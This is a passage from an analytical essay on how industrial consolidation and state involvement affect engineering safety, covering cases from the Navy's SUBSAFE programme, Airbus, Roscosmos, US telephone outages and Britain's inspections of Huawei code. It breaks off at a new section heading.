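Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had found substandard pipe joints in the submarine Thresher before it was lost. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only where this would not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard when Thresher went to sea.

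Two months after the submarine Thresher sank, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that aims only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. It covers only the parts that matter for this, such as the hull, the pipes open to the sea and the system that empties the ballast tanks. The Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing of these parts. After the sinking, it limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had recertified that submarine.

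Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a recorded fact that someone else can verify, such as a measurement or test result. An experienced welder's word that a joint is sound does not count. If a worker later opens a certified system, the shipyard has to record the work and prove again that the system is sound. Boeing's factory had no such record of the work on the door plug.

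The Navy audits each new submarine before its first sea trials and again after major overhauls. It also audits the shipyards and offices that do the work, to see whether they follow the rules between inspections.

The Navy also divides authority over submarine safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule could not change a safety requirement without approval from the engineers who set the requirements and from a separate organisation that checks compliance. The Navy granted few exceptions, and the programme was "relatively immune to budget pressures". NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, controlled both the engineering and the safety reviews.

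The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which is separate from SUBSAFE, has similar practices. Its director serves for at least eight years, about four times as long as the average manager of a military space programme in 2003. The programme records why each technical requirement exists, so that the reasons aren't lost when veterans retire. If nobody in a discussion disagrees, its leaders are supposed to look for objections. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's Challenger accident. By 2003 its reactors had run for a combined 5,500 years without an accident.

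The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, by its own count. Since then it has lost only one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

Including the early decades exaggerates the improvement, because the first submarines were primitive. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so the improvement is still very large. SUBSAFE accounts for only part of it, since crews also gained better navigation and training. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had also looked for successful programmes to compare with NASA, and its chairman was a retired admiral.

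### Two shipyards

Several American shipyards were building nuclear submarines when SUBSAFE began. Since the 1970s only two have built them, General Dynamics' Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, and they now share the work on each submarine. SUBSAFE's certification rules therefore came before most of the consolidation, and the good safety record continued through it.

In 2001 General Dynamics tried to buy Newport News, which would have left one company building all the Navy's nuclear ships. The Pentagon opposed the deal. Five years later, when it backed the rocket merger that created United Launch Alliance, it explained that both mergers might have pooled skilled workers, but only the second would improve a factor critical to safety. That distinction is debatable, because shipyard welders also need regular practice.

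Relying on two yards leaves the Navy with few options when the work is bad. In September 2024 Newport News disclosed that some welds on submarines and aircraft carriers did not meet its standards, and its president said some welders had knowingly broken the rules. The yard found the problem itself and reported it to the Navy. The Navy could not have moved the work elsewhere, because Electric Boat, the other yard, was already behind schedule.

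A foundry in Tacoma, further down the supply chain, did worse. It was the Navy's main source of high-strength steel castings for submarines, and in 2020 it admitted that it had delivered castings that failed the Navy's requirements. Its chief metallurgist had falsified strength tests from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered records. For three decades, some of the Navy's objective evidence was false. Paperwork provides a second check only if someone sometimes repeats the tests. No submarine sank because of the falsified tests, and the large safety margins in the design probably helped.

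### SpaceX and Vulcan

SpaceX's record helps test whether United Launch Alliance was reliable because it had no rivals. SpaceX had to win business from an established supplier, and for several years it was the less reliable of the two. The Air Force spent $60 million and assigned 100 people to certifying SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, finishing in May 2015. A month later, a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up in flight. In September 2016, another exploded on the launch pad and destroyed a customer's satellite.

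Since then the Falcon 9 has become one of the most reliable rockets ever built. From 2017 to 2024 it flew more than 350 times and failed once, in July 2024, when an upper stage malfunctioned and SpaceX lost a group of its own satellites.

United Launch Alliance had to develop a cheaper rocket, the Vulcan, to compete. By February 2026 Vulcan had flown four times and delivered its payloads each time, but a solid booster had malfunctioned on two of the flights, including the second, in October 2024, when a booster's nozzle broke off. Another company makes the boosters, but United Launch Alliance, as the prime contractor, is responsible for checking them. Four flights are too few to compare with the Falcon 9's hundreds, and the Falcon 9 also had trouble when it was new.

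| Launches | Suppliers | Customer's checks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Delta and Titan, ten months in 1998–99 | Two | Weakened by cuts | 5 in 25 |
| Atlas II, Delta II and Titan, from 2000 | Two, then one | Strengthened | 0 in 109 |
| All United Launch Alliance rockets, 2006–14 | One | Strong | 0 in 81 |
| Falcon 9, 2017–24 | Two, competing | Strong for military launches, lighter for others | 1 in more than 350 |

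The second and third rows overlap because United Launch Alliance took over the Delta II. Even so, the number of suppliers is a poor guide to the failure rate, since two suppliers had a bad record in 1998–99 and a very good one soon afterwards. Care returned when the customer began to check the work and pay for it. This was years before United Launch Alliance existed, so the merger did not create that care, though it may have helped to preserve it while launches were scarce.

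A demanding government customer can't be the whole explanation either, since most Falcon 9 flights carry SpaceX's own satellites. If one of those flights fails, SpaceX loses the payload too, so it has a strong reason to be careful even without an outside inspector. It also gets plenty of practice, with more than 130 Falcon 9 launches in 2024. The Pentagon was therefore probably right in 2006 that frequent launches make a team more reliable, but wrong if it thought only a merger could provide them. That view would have been understandable, since hardly anyone was buying launches at the time.

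In 2015 Welch led another review, which advised that national security still required at least two launch companies, partly to reduce the risk that a single failure would stop all launches. In December 2024, while Vulcan was still waiting for certification, the military moved a navigation satellite from Vulcan to a Falcon 9. Because a second company's rocket was available, the military did not have to choose between launching the satellite late and using a rocket it had not finished checking.

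## How political bargains shaped state-backed aerospace groups in Europe and Russia

After the Titan failures, the US Air Force could concentrate on getting working rockets because it was only a customer. A government that owns a company, or brokers its creation, usually wants other things too, such as jobs at home, its own nationals in senior posts and a share of the work in proportion to its funding. These demands can divide a design along national borders. If one country insists on building the fuselage and another the wings, the engineers who have to make the parts fit together may work for managers who answer to different governments.

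### How the owners divided Airbus

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium whose national partners each built part of the aircraft in their own factories. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS, now called Airbus. Gartzke (2010), in *The Boeing / McDonnell Douglas and EADS Mergers*, interprets the merger as a Franco-German attempt to keep Europe's industry independent while American companies were combining.

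The founders of EADS wanted a single company without national divisions, but they could agree on it only by treating France and Germany as equals. Le Grand and Ries (2007), in *La situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, a report for the French Senate, recount that DaimlerChrysler, which owned the German partner, would not accept intervention by the French state. If France had refused its terms, DaimlerChrysler might have joined Britain's BAE Systems instead. The French state therefore took 15 per cent of EADS without a seat on the board.

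The French and German shareholders of EADS each chose five of its eleven directors. Spain had the eleventh, but decisions needed seven votes, so its director could not settle a dispute between the French and German sides. EADS also had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role.

Airbus's partners divided the work among its 16 sites more by political bargaining than by industrial logic, according to Le Grand and Ries. Hamburg built fuselage sections for the A380, the world's largest airliner, and sent them to Toulouse, where workers attached the wings and nose. The aircraft then flew back to Hamburg for its cabin and paint. When Airbus wanted to change this arrangement in 2006, German politicians objected that Germany would lose jobs, DW reported. France and Germany could not agree on which plants to close, and the outsider hired to restructure Airbus left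 after 100 days, according to FlightGlobal.

It is harder to say how much the governments interfered in daily management. Le Grand and Ries criticise political appointments at the top of EADS, but elsewhere they call the impression of state interference largely unfounded. The rules the governments and shareholders agreed in 2000 probably did more damage than any later instruction from a minister.

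### The A380's wiring

An A380 contains about 530 kilometres of electrical cable, made up of roughly 100,000 wires. Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, wanted engineers in every country to design the aircraft with the same program, Catia 5, which fed their work into a shared three-dimensional model. *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (Seattle Times, 2006) reports that the German engineers refused and kept using the older Catia 4. The way they entered their drawings distorted the shared model. When production began in 2004, some wires were too short to connect the fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend where the model showed them bending.

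Forgeard told the French Senate that the Hamburg teams had not checked their drawings against the overall design, and that the fault was found only much later, in Toulouse. Airbus played down the problem for two years, but postponed deliveries three times between June 2005 and October 2006. It had originally planned to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009, but its October 2006 schedule included only 39. Workers had to wire the first 25 largely by hand. A French National Assembly document puts the cost between 2006 and 2010 at €4.8 billion in operating profit and €6.3 billion in cash.

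Hamburg's refusal made some sense locally, because its engineers would have had to spend time learning Catia 5 while much of the benefit went to Toulouse, where the sections had to fit together. In an ordinary company, a senior manager can settle such a conflict with an order, but at Airbus an order could look like one country telling another what to do. Jean-François Knepper, a French union leader, accused the Germans of hiding the trouble to protect their jobs, though he was also arguing that job cuts should fall on Germany.

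National rivalry was only part of the cause of the A380 delays. Arnaud Lagardère, one of EADS's two chairmen, blamed a feud between two Frenchmen. He said Forgeard had neglected the A380 while lobbying ministers for the top job at EADS. Airbus itself said that it had introduced the three-dimensional model late and that staff were still learning to use it (reproduced in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan*, 2006). Le Grand and Ries also point out that EADS's other programmes had the same owners but did not have these difficulties.

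Boeing's 787 was delayed even longer than the A380, although no government had divided the work on it. Both manufacturers spread a complicated design among organisations they could not properly coordinate. Political bargaining can lead to this arrangement and makes it harder to undo.

The A380's wiring failure was very expensive but not dangerous. A wire that is too short stops the assembly line, so nobody could deliver the aircraft without noticing the problem, but missing data are much easier to overlook.

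### The crash at Seville

Airbus developed the A400M, a military transport aircraft, for seven countries. It had promised to run the project on commercial lines, but AIN (2009) reports that each country received airframe work in proportion to its stake. For the engine, the American company Pratt & Whitney made a first bid in 2003 that was almost 20 per cent below that of Europrop, a European consortium, according to SpaceWar. Airbus gave Europrop time to lower its price, reportedly under pressure from governments led by France, and then chose it. The French defence ministry later told the National Assembly that Airbus had been responsible for the choice.

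On 9 May 2015 a new A400M took off from Seville on a test flight. Three of its four engines stopped responding properly within minutes, and it crashed in a field, killing four of the six people on board. The computers on those three engines lacked the calibration data they needed to interpret the force each engine was producing.

*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts from the Spanish military's confidential investigation. Airbus workers' first attempt to install the engine software failed and erased the data, which later attempts did not restore. The pilots received no warning before take-off. In the air, the affected engines froze at full power. Controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust, and the engines then locked at idle.

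In October 2014, Europrop had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certified the aircraft for civil use, about a similar danger. It said a mistake during installation could erase engine data without alerting the technicians. The investigators judged the response inadequate and thought the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis.

Airbus and Europrop also disagreed about who should have installed the software. Europrop said civil rules gave it the authority to do so with its own staff and equipment. Airbus said military rules applied, and Spanish officials agreed. Because the aircraft had mixed civil and military status, the two companies had different ideas about who was in charge of a safety-critical job.

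This confusion came partly from how governments set up the programme. But the governments did not erase the data, and Pratt & Whitney's engine would have needed software too. Private companies also lose track of hazards when work passes between them, as ValuJet and its maintenance contractor did. The warning is more troubling, because the supplier reported the weakness seven months before the crash and neither the manufacturer nor the regulator did enough about it.

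Airbus acted faster afterwards. DW reported that within ten days the company had found a possible flaw through its own checks and, without waiting for the official investigation, told operators to inspect their engine computers.

### Airliners, reforms and an outside regulator

None of this seems to have made Airbus's airliners unusually dangerous. The A320 family has had roughly one fatal accident for every ten million flights, about the same rate as the generation of Boeing 737s before the MAX. Nobody has died in an A380 accident. Accident rates also depend on airlines, pilots and weather, so these figures don't prove that Airbus's engineering is better than anyone else's. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that state backing must make a manufacturer careless.

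EADS also reformed itself after the A380 crisis. In July 2007 it moved to one chairman and one chief executive, although the top posts would still alternate between France and Germany every five years. HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007) quotes Nicolas Sarkozy, then the French president, as saying that Airbus and EADS "should be managed like companies and not like international organizations". Knepper replied that nothing had changed. Airbus did start to build a common design system for its sites, which would be ready from the 26th A380, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*.

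A larger change followed in 2012. EADS (2012) announced that France and Germany would each hold up to about 12 per cent of the shares and Spain about 4 per cent. No group of directors or shareholders would have a veto, and at least eight of the twelve directors would be independent. The German federal government had not previously held shares, so in one respect the company became more state-owned. But the states gave up the right to bargain over management, which had caused more trouble than their shareholdings. They still own about a quarter of Airbus, according to Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG* (2026).

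The next new airliner, the A350, reached its first customer in late 2014, more than a year late but without a wiring crisis. This fits the view that the reforms helped, although engineers who had just dealt with the A380's problems would probably have been more careful anyway. An A400M crashed after the reforms, but that programme's rules dated from 2003, before the reforms.

Airbus also has a regulator that none of its owners controls. The European Union created EASA, which took over the certification of new designs from national authorities in 2003. France can't order it to approve an aircraft to save a factory in Toulouse. But EASA's independence has limits, because it too relies on manufacturers' engineers and gets much of its income from fees that manufacturers pay. Before an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, EASA knew that ice had blocked the same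 kind of speed sensor on other flights, but it had not required airlines to replace the sensors.

A more recent case is encouraging. In October 2025 an A320 suddenly lost altitude over the Gulf of Mexico, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family in service, and EASA made the instruction compulsory the same day. The disruption was embarrassing and costly, but Airbus and EASA acted before a crash occurred.

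### Russia merges its space industry

The Soviet Union designed its rockets and spacecraft in competing bureaus, as The Planetary Society's *The Roscosmos State Corporation for Space Activities* recounts. Russia inherited many of the bureaus' factories, which had little money and an ageing workforce. In December 2010, Russia began losing rockets unusually often.

On 2 July 2013 a Proton rocket carrying three navigation satellites veered off course just after launch from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and crashed within about half a minute. Investigators found that workers had installed three sensors upside down. The sensors had arrows showing which way was up, and damage to the mounting suggested someone had forced them into place. A supervisor and a quality inspector had reportedly signed for the work. Electrical tests before launch couldn't detect the mistake, because an upside-down sensor still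 sends a signal.

Two people had therefore checked the job on paper, but neither check worked. The government responded by reorganising the industry. In December 2013 President Vladimir Putin created the United Rocket and Space Corporation, which was to take over the factories from the space agency, Roscosmos. It would absorb 48 organisations and 14 enterprises under full state control, according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Signs Asset Merger for New Space Corporation* (2014).

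Another Proton crashed in May 2014, the fifth since 2010. The Moscow Times' *Proton Rocket Crash Spurs Space Industry Consolidation* reported that Igor Komarov, who ran the new corporation, said the crash reflected "a serious systemic crisis" at the Proton's manufacturer and would speed up the merger.

This first plan had a clear safety advantage because the agency ordering the rockets would have been separate from the corporation building them. In January 2015 the government abandoned the split and merged the two into a state corporation, also called Roscosmos. The new body would both carry out space policy and manage the industry (The Moscow Times, 2015), so any official who wanted to reject a rocket would work for the organisation that had built it.

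Safety may not have been the main reason for the change. *Turf War Seen at Heart of Russian Space Industry Shake-Up* (Bodner, 2015) quotes analysts who suspected that a friend of Putin's was trying to gain control of the defence industry. Komarov, who took charge of the merged corporation, had run Russia's largest carmaker, according to SpaceNews.

### Whether Russian launches became safer

Russia's failures continued for several years after the merger, and many still came from simple mistakes on the ground.

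| Date | Stage of the reform | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Before | Workers put too much propellant in a Proton's upper stage |
| July 2013 | Before | Workers installed a Proton's sensors upside down |
| May 2015 | During | A pump failed in a Proton's third-stage steering engine |
| November 2017 | After | Guidance software mishandled a Soyuz launch from a new site |
| October 2018 | After | Workers bent a sensor pin while assembling a Soyuz, and its two-person crew had to make an emergency landing |

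Between December 2010 and May 2015, about 10 of Russia's roughly 135 launches, or about 7 per cent, failed outright. Over the next three and a half years, 3 of about 67 did. At the old rate, about 5 would have failed, and 3 or fewer would fail by luck around 30 per cent of the time. The merger therefore brought no clear improvement at first.

Russia's established rockets then flew more than 100 times without a failure from late 2018 to the end of 2024. This was partly because Russia was launching far fewer Protons, which had accounted for six of the ten earlier failures but only about a third of the launches. Its other rockets had been failing about 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be less than 2 per cent, so those rockets had probably improved as well.

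Several other changes could explain this record, but some came too late to have caused the original failures. Western sanctions began in 2014, after most of those rockets had crashed, and the merger was not complete until 2015. Low pay is a more plausible cause. According to the Jackson School of International Studies, a Russian cosmonaut earned $26,000 in 2012, compared with $63,000 to $139,000 for a NASA astronaut. These figures are only indirect evidence about technicians' pay, but factories that pay badly struggle to replace retiring experts.

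Russia's launches fell from more than 30 a year in 2013 and 2014 to 17 in 2024, but this did not lead to more failures. More failures would be expected if practice makes launch teams more reliable, as the Pentagon argued in 2006, but most of the remaining launches used versions of the Soyuz rocket, so its teams still got regular practice. The sanctions did more damage to satellites, which had depended on Western electronics.

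Roscosmos, the merged corporation, may deserve some credit for how it handled a manufacturing defect. In early 2017 it recalled 71 rocket engines after discovering that a factory had used the wrong metal in some of them, and it kept the Proton rocket grounded for about a year. As the single owner, it could do this without arguing with a supplier. But the state had merged nearly the whole industry, so no independent Russian company remains for comparison.

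Other parts of the programme did not improve as much. A new space station module fired its thrusters by mistake after docking in 2021, and a Moon lander crashed in 2023. On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz carried three people safely from Baikonur to the space station, but the blast from the launch threw a large service platform into the trench below the pad, apparently because workers had not secured it properly. Russia was using no other pad for crewed flights, so it could not launch anyone else until the pad was repaired.

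### Why the two groups responded differently

Airbus and Roscosmos both grew out of government-led mergers, but more parties can reject Airbus's products. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency can refuse to certify an airliner. Roscosmos answers to a government that also relies on it to carry out space policy, and the state commissions that investigate its failures draw heavily on the industry's own experts.

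Airbus sells most of its aircraft to airlines that could buy from Boeing. During the A380 crisis, FedEx cancelled its order and Emirates sent auditors to Airbus's factories. Russia's Proton rocket once had foreign customers who could also go elsewhere. Many moved to SpaceX after the Proton's failures, and most of Russia's remaining Western customers left after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NASA is an exception. Its astronauts still fly on the Soyuz, so it has a strong interest in how Russia investigates accidents. Sanctions may therefore have harmed safety by removing demanding customers, even if they didn't cause any particular failure.

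People at Airbus are also freer to talk about faults than their Russian counterparts. In 2006 its production chief and union leaders openly discussed the A380's problems with a newspaper, and the following year executives blamed each other in front of senators. In 2021 Russia's security service published a list of unclassified subjects, including problems at Roscosmos, and anyone who collected information about them could be labelled a "foreign agent". A Russian engineer can still report a fault to a superior, but outsiders are less likely to find out if the superior ignores it. Europe is not always open either. Spain, for example, kept its A400M investigation confidential.

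### Europe's next mergers

European governments and companies now want more mergers, mainly because they are rearming and trust the United States less. In October 2025 Airbus, France's Thales and Italy's Leonardo agreed to combine their satellite businesses in a company with about 25,000 employees, which they hope will start operating in 2027. They stressed scale and European independence.

de Cordoue (2026), in *Why consolidate the European defence industry?*, makes the wider case for mergers from the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank. He argues that they would reduce duplication, make better use of scarce engineers and create companies able to compete worldwide. Safety is not among his arguments. But he thinks the A400M suffered more from disagreements between governments than from poor management, and that governments could avoid such disputes by giving joint projects to a single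 multinational company.

The A380 is a problem for this argument. EADS was supposed to be that kind of company, but for its first seven years the governments' bargain continued inside it. A new merger would be more likely to help engineers if its founders agreed from the start that one person could choose the design software for every site. The point about scarce engineers is stronger, and a merger could matter for safety if the merged company had those engineers check each other's work.

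When the Pentagon backed United Launch Alliance in 2006, it claimed that the merger would make launches more reliable, which critics could test. Europe's satellite makers have mostly promised growth and savings from their merger, so it could meet its stated aims even if more satellites failed.

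## How consolidation in telecoms spread single errors

In November 2025, Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 A320s. A single instruction could cover all of them because they shared a design, which was also why one weakness affected so many aircraft. Shared designs create a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems at once. Telephone networks are a good place to study such failures because operators copy the same software onto hundreds of machines, and regulators have counted the customers who lost service when it failed.

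Consolidation can make outages worse in two ways that people often confuse. A merged firm may grow careless and make more mistakes, or it may make as many mistakes as before, but each one affects more people.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose a hospital has lines from two networks, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year:

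0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose both networks use the same software, which fails 0.5 per cent of the time and accounts for half of each network's failures. Each network is as reliable as before, but the hospital loses both lines whenever the software fails, which is about 44 hours a year. Unrelated faults that coincide add only 13 minutes.

Engineers often write this with β for the share of failures that have a common cause and p for each network's failure rate:

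chance that both are down ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Even if only a tenth of failures come from shared software (β = 0.1), the hospital loses both lines about 0.11 per cent of the time, eleven times as often as it would with unrelated networks.

Shared software can make outages larger without increasing the average number of people who lose service. Suppose ten companies have a million customers each, and each company runs its own software, which fails once every ten years. On average, a million customers a year have an outage. If all ten companies switch to one program that also fails once every ten years, the average is the same, but all ten million customers lose service on the same day, even though no company has become more careless. The single large failure is worse than ten small ones because nobody can borrow a neighbour's phone to call an ambulance.

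In the model of a firm's choice of care, a firm accepts an accident probability of k/B, where B is the firm's own loss from an accident. If a software supplier had to pay for all its customers' losses, having ten times as many customers would make B ten times as large. The supplier would then cut the probability of a failure to a tenth, and the expected harm would stay the same. But suppliers rarely pay anything close to the full loss, so as they gain customers, the harm from a failure tends to grow faster than their incentive to prevent it.

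### How the Bell System became a monopoly

US law began to favour a single telephone company long before the Cold War. AT&T and the local companies it controlled, together called the Bell System, lost their main patent protection in 1894. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, about 6,000 independent companies then started. Hundreds of towns had two telephone systems, and customers of one could not call customers of the other. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, argued that one regulated company should run a single network.

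AT&T promised in 1913 to stop buying competitors if the federal regulator objected. The Willis-Graham Act (U.S. Congress, 1921) let the regulator approve any telephone merger it found to be in the public interest, and exempted approved mergers from any federal law forbidding them. A House committee had concluded that "there is nothing to be gained by local competition in the telephone business" (Center for American Progress).

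The state had a very strong role in telephone consolidation. Congress suspended competition law to allow the mergers, and the regulator approved nearly all of them. Broadband Breakfast counts 271 approvals out of 274 acquisitions between 1921 and 1934. The Center for American Progress gives 223 of 234 by 1924, which can't be a count of the same thing because it implies more refusals in a shorter period. The approval rate is at least 95 per cent on both counts. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from 64 per cent in 1921 to 83 per cent in 1939.

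Regulators set Bell's charges to cover its costs and a return on its investment, so Bell could profit from spending on reliability. To take invented figures, if regulators allowed a return of 8 per cent and Bell could raise money at 6 per cent, a spare switch costing $100 million would earn shareholders an extra $2 million a year, even if nobody ever needed it. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that such rules encourage a company to invest too much. That can be good for safety, as it was when the Pentagon paid rocket makers' costs.

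Alchian and Kessel had warned that managers of a regulated monopoly might spend its surplus on lavish offices, but AT&T spent a lot of its surplus on Bell Laboratories and very durable equipment. It designed its switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year. No comparable national record shows how often the old network met this goal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over telephone regulation in 1934, had little information about outages until 1992, eight years after a court-approved settlement separated AT&T from its local companies.

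### One line of code in 114 switches

By 1990 AT&T had competitors but still carried about two-thirds of long-distance calls. On the afternoon of 15 January that year, its network collapsed for nine hours, and about half of its long-distance calls failed. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) explains how the fault spread.

A switch in New York spent four seconds resetting and signaled the other switches to stop sending it calls. When it came back, it sent out the calls that had built up. Another switch received a message from New York and began to update its records, but a second message arrived less than a hundredth of a second later. Because of one misplaced instruction, the software wrote the second message over data it needed. The switch detected the damage and shut down to reset, handing over to a backup processor, which ran the same software and failed the same way. When the switch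 recovered, it sent out its own backlog and triggered the same fault in others.

AT&T had put the faulty instruction into all 114 of its long-distance switches in an update the previous month. The backup processors protected against the failure of a single machine, but not against an error that every machine shared. Traffic on AT&T's older signalling system survived, which suggests that the new system's uniformity was the weakness.

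There is little sign that AT&T had grown careless. It had tested the update thoroughly, and the software had worked through the busy Christmas season. The company also had a strong reason to be careful, because it was relying on its reputation for reliability to win back customers (*AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). But its operators made the harm worse by refusing, for the first few hours, to give callers the numbers they needed to reach competitors' networks.

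The state's role in this outage was moderate. Earlier governments had helped AT&T grow, but the 1984 settlement had already shrunk it. A much smaller company would probably also have run one program on all its switches. In 1998, when AT&T had many more competitors, a flaw in one switch on its data network overloaded the other 145 (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

### Separate companies with the same supplier

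In June and July 1991, local telephone networks failed in Los Angeles, the Washington area, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. The networks belonged to different companies, which had been part of the Bell System until 1984, but all of them had bought signalling computers from DSC Communications, a Texas supplier. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) reports that a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a short piece of code meant to fix an earlier mistake. On 26 June alone, five million Bell Atlantic customers lost service for eight hours.

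DSC had sent out the changes without major testing because it thought they were too small to need it, according to a news report used in teaching material from NSTA, an association of science teachers. The 1991 failures are therefore evidence of carelessness as well as of how much further one supplier's error could spread. But the government had not encouraged DSC's position as a shared supplier. It had split up DSC's customers, which then chose the same equipment.

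The Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information* reports the FCC's finding that Bell Atlantic staff did not know about a failure that had occurred at Pacific Bell sixteen days before theirs. A single company would probably have warned its engineers. The break-up had removed this advantage of a monopoly but left the companies exposed to the same fault. Some officials blamed "cutthroat" competition and weaker regulation for the year's outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*. However, the FCC found no evidence that the network as a whole had become less reliable.

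### What the outage figures show

For *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), GAO asked the main telephone companies about every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. The companies reported 1,006 outages, which affected 69.3 million customers in total. The last column shows the average number of customers affected per outage.

| Cause | Outages | Customers affected | Average per outage |
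|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 273 | 8.0 million | 29,000 |
| Software | 198 | 37.0 million | 187,000 |
| Cable cuts | 157 | 6.4 million | 41,000 |
| Telephone company errors | 148 | 10.8 million | 73,000 |

On average, a software outage affected more than six times as many customers as a hardware outage. One software failure in 1990, probably AT&T's, affected 21.7 million customers. Without it, the average software outage still affected about 78,000 customers, more than twice as many as the average hardware outage. Ten of the 1,006 outages accounted for over half of all customers affected.

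Software looks much less dangerous in the outages that companies reported to the FCC between April 1992 and March 1994. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured lost service by multiplying the number of customers affected by the length of each outage. Software faults caused 14 per cent of the outages but only 2 per cent of the lost service. Overloaded networks caused 44 per cent of the lost service, and mistakes by telephone staff caused 14 per cent, about half of it when they were updating software or entering data.

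The two studies are compatible. Software failures affect many people but tend to be short, because staff can often restart a switch within the hour, whereas a cable damaged by a storm may be out of service for days. The two years Kuhn studied also included no software failure like AT&T's, and the average for such rare, large failures depends heavily on the years chosen.

Kuhn put the network's availability above 99.999 per cent, or about five minutes of lost service a year. This seems too high. The outages in the two-year study add up to about 17 billion lost customer-minutes across the country's roughly 145 million lines, or about an hour a year for each line. Nearly half of that came from overloads, during which many calls still got through. Even an hour a year is a good record for a network that a court had recently divided. The figures can't show whether the old monopoly was more reliable,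 but they don't support the fear that breaking it up would ruin reliability.

The break-up also created fewer independent networks than companies. A National Academies committee found in 1989 that competing networks offered "less than meets the eye" as backups, because some ran their cables along the same routes. It also warned that telephone companies were moving calls onto fewer cables, switches and buildings to save money. In May 1988 a fire at one office in Hinsdale, Illinois, had disrupted service for tens of thousands of homes and businesses, some of them for weeks.

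### Britain inspects Huawei's code

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, is a rare example of a state-favoured supplier whose engineering can be examined. Chinese state banks have lent heavily to its customers, and the government treats it as a national champion. But China did not create it by merging companies, and Huawei says its employees own it. It also had to compete hard with Ericsson and Nokia abroad, so its record is better evidence of the effects of state support than of the effects of lacking rivals.

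In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff there held British security clearances, and outside auditors checked each year that headquarters could not interfere with their work. An oversight board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on the results.

The centre's engineers read Huawei's source code, but telecoms operators install a version that a computer has translated from it. The engineers therefore needed to repeat the translation to confirm that they had read the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) found that Huawei's translation process was not repeatable. After a lot of work, the engineers reproduced the translation for one of four test products. Huawei also relied on other companies' software that would lose its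 normal support in 2020, years before the products were due to be retired. The board said it could now give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the security risks.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher than the previous year's. It described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and said the company had made no material progress. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of a common security library, OpenSSL, in four different versions. If someone discovers a flaw in such a library, engineers have to find and correct every copy. A later version of the software had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

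Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid certain unsafe ways of copying data. In part of the base station's software, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions still used unsafe versions. Some programmers had also given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so the code appeared to follow the rule. The board suspected that they were "actively working to hide bad coding practice". This resembles the mechanical use of good practices that the IAEA group warned about. It is also more direct evidence of a poor safety culture than any staff survey.

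Huawei, which had rejected similar findings from the centre in 2016, now accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The board wanted a detailed plan before it gave Huawei any credit for the promise. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) found limited progress and kept the same low level of assurance, though it added that this did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable. The 2021 report still gave only limited assurance.

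The National Cyber Security Centre believed the defects came from poor basic engineering, not from the Chinese state. The reports do not show that Huawei was worse than its competitors, because no similar centre was publishing inspections of Ericsson's or Nokia's code. The board regarded the discoveries as a sign that its inspections were working. Huawei had sold equipment around the world for years before outsiders examined it this closely.

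### An expired certificate

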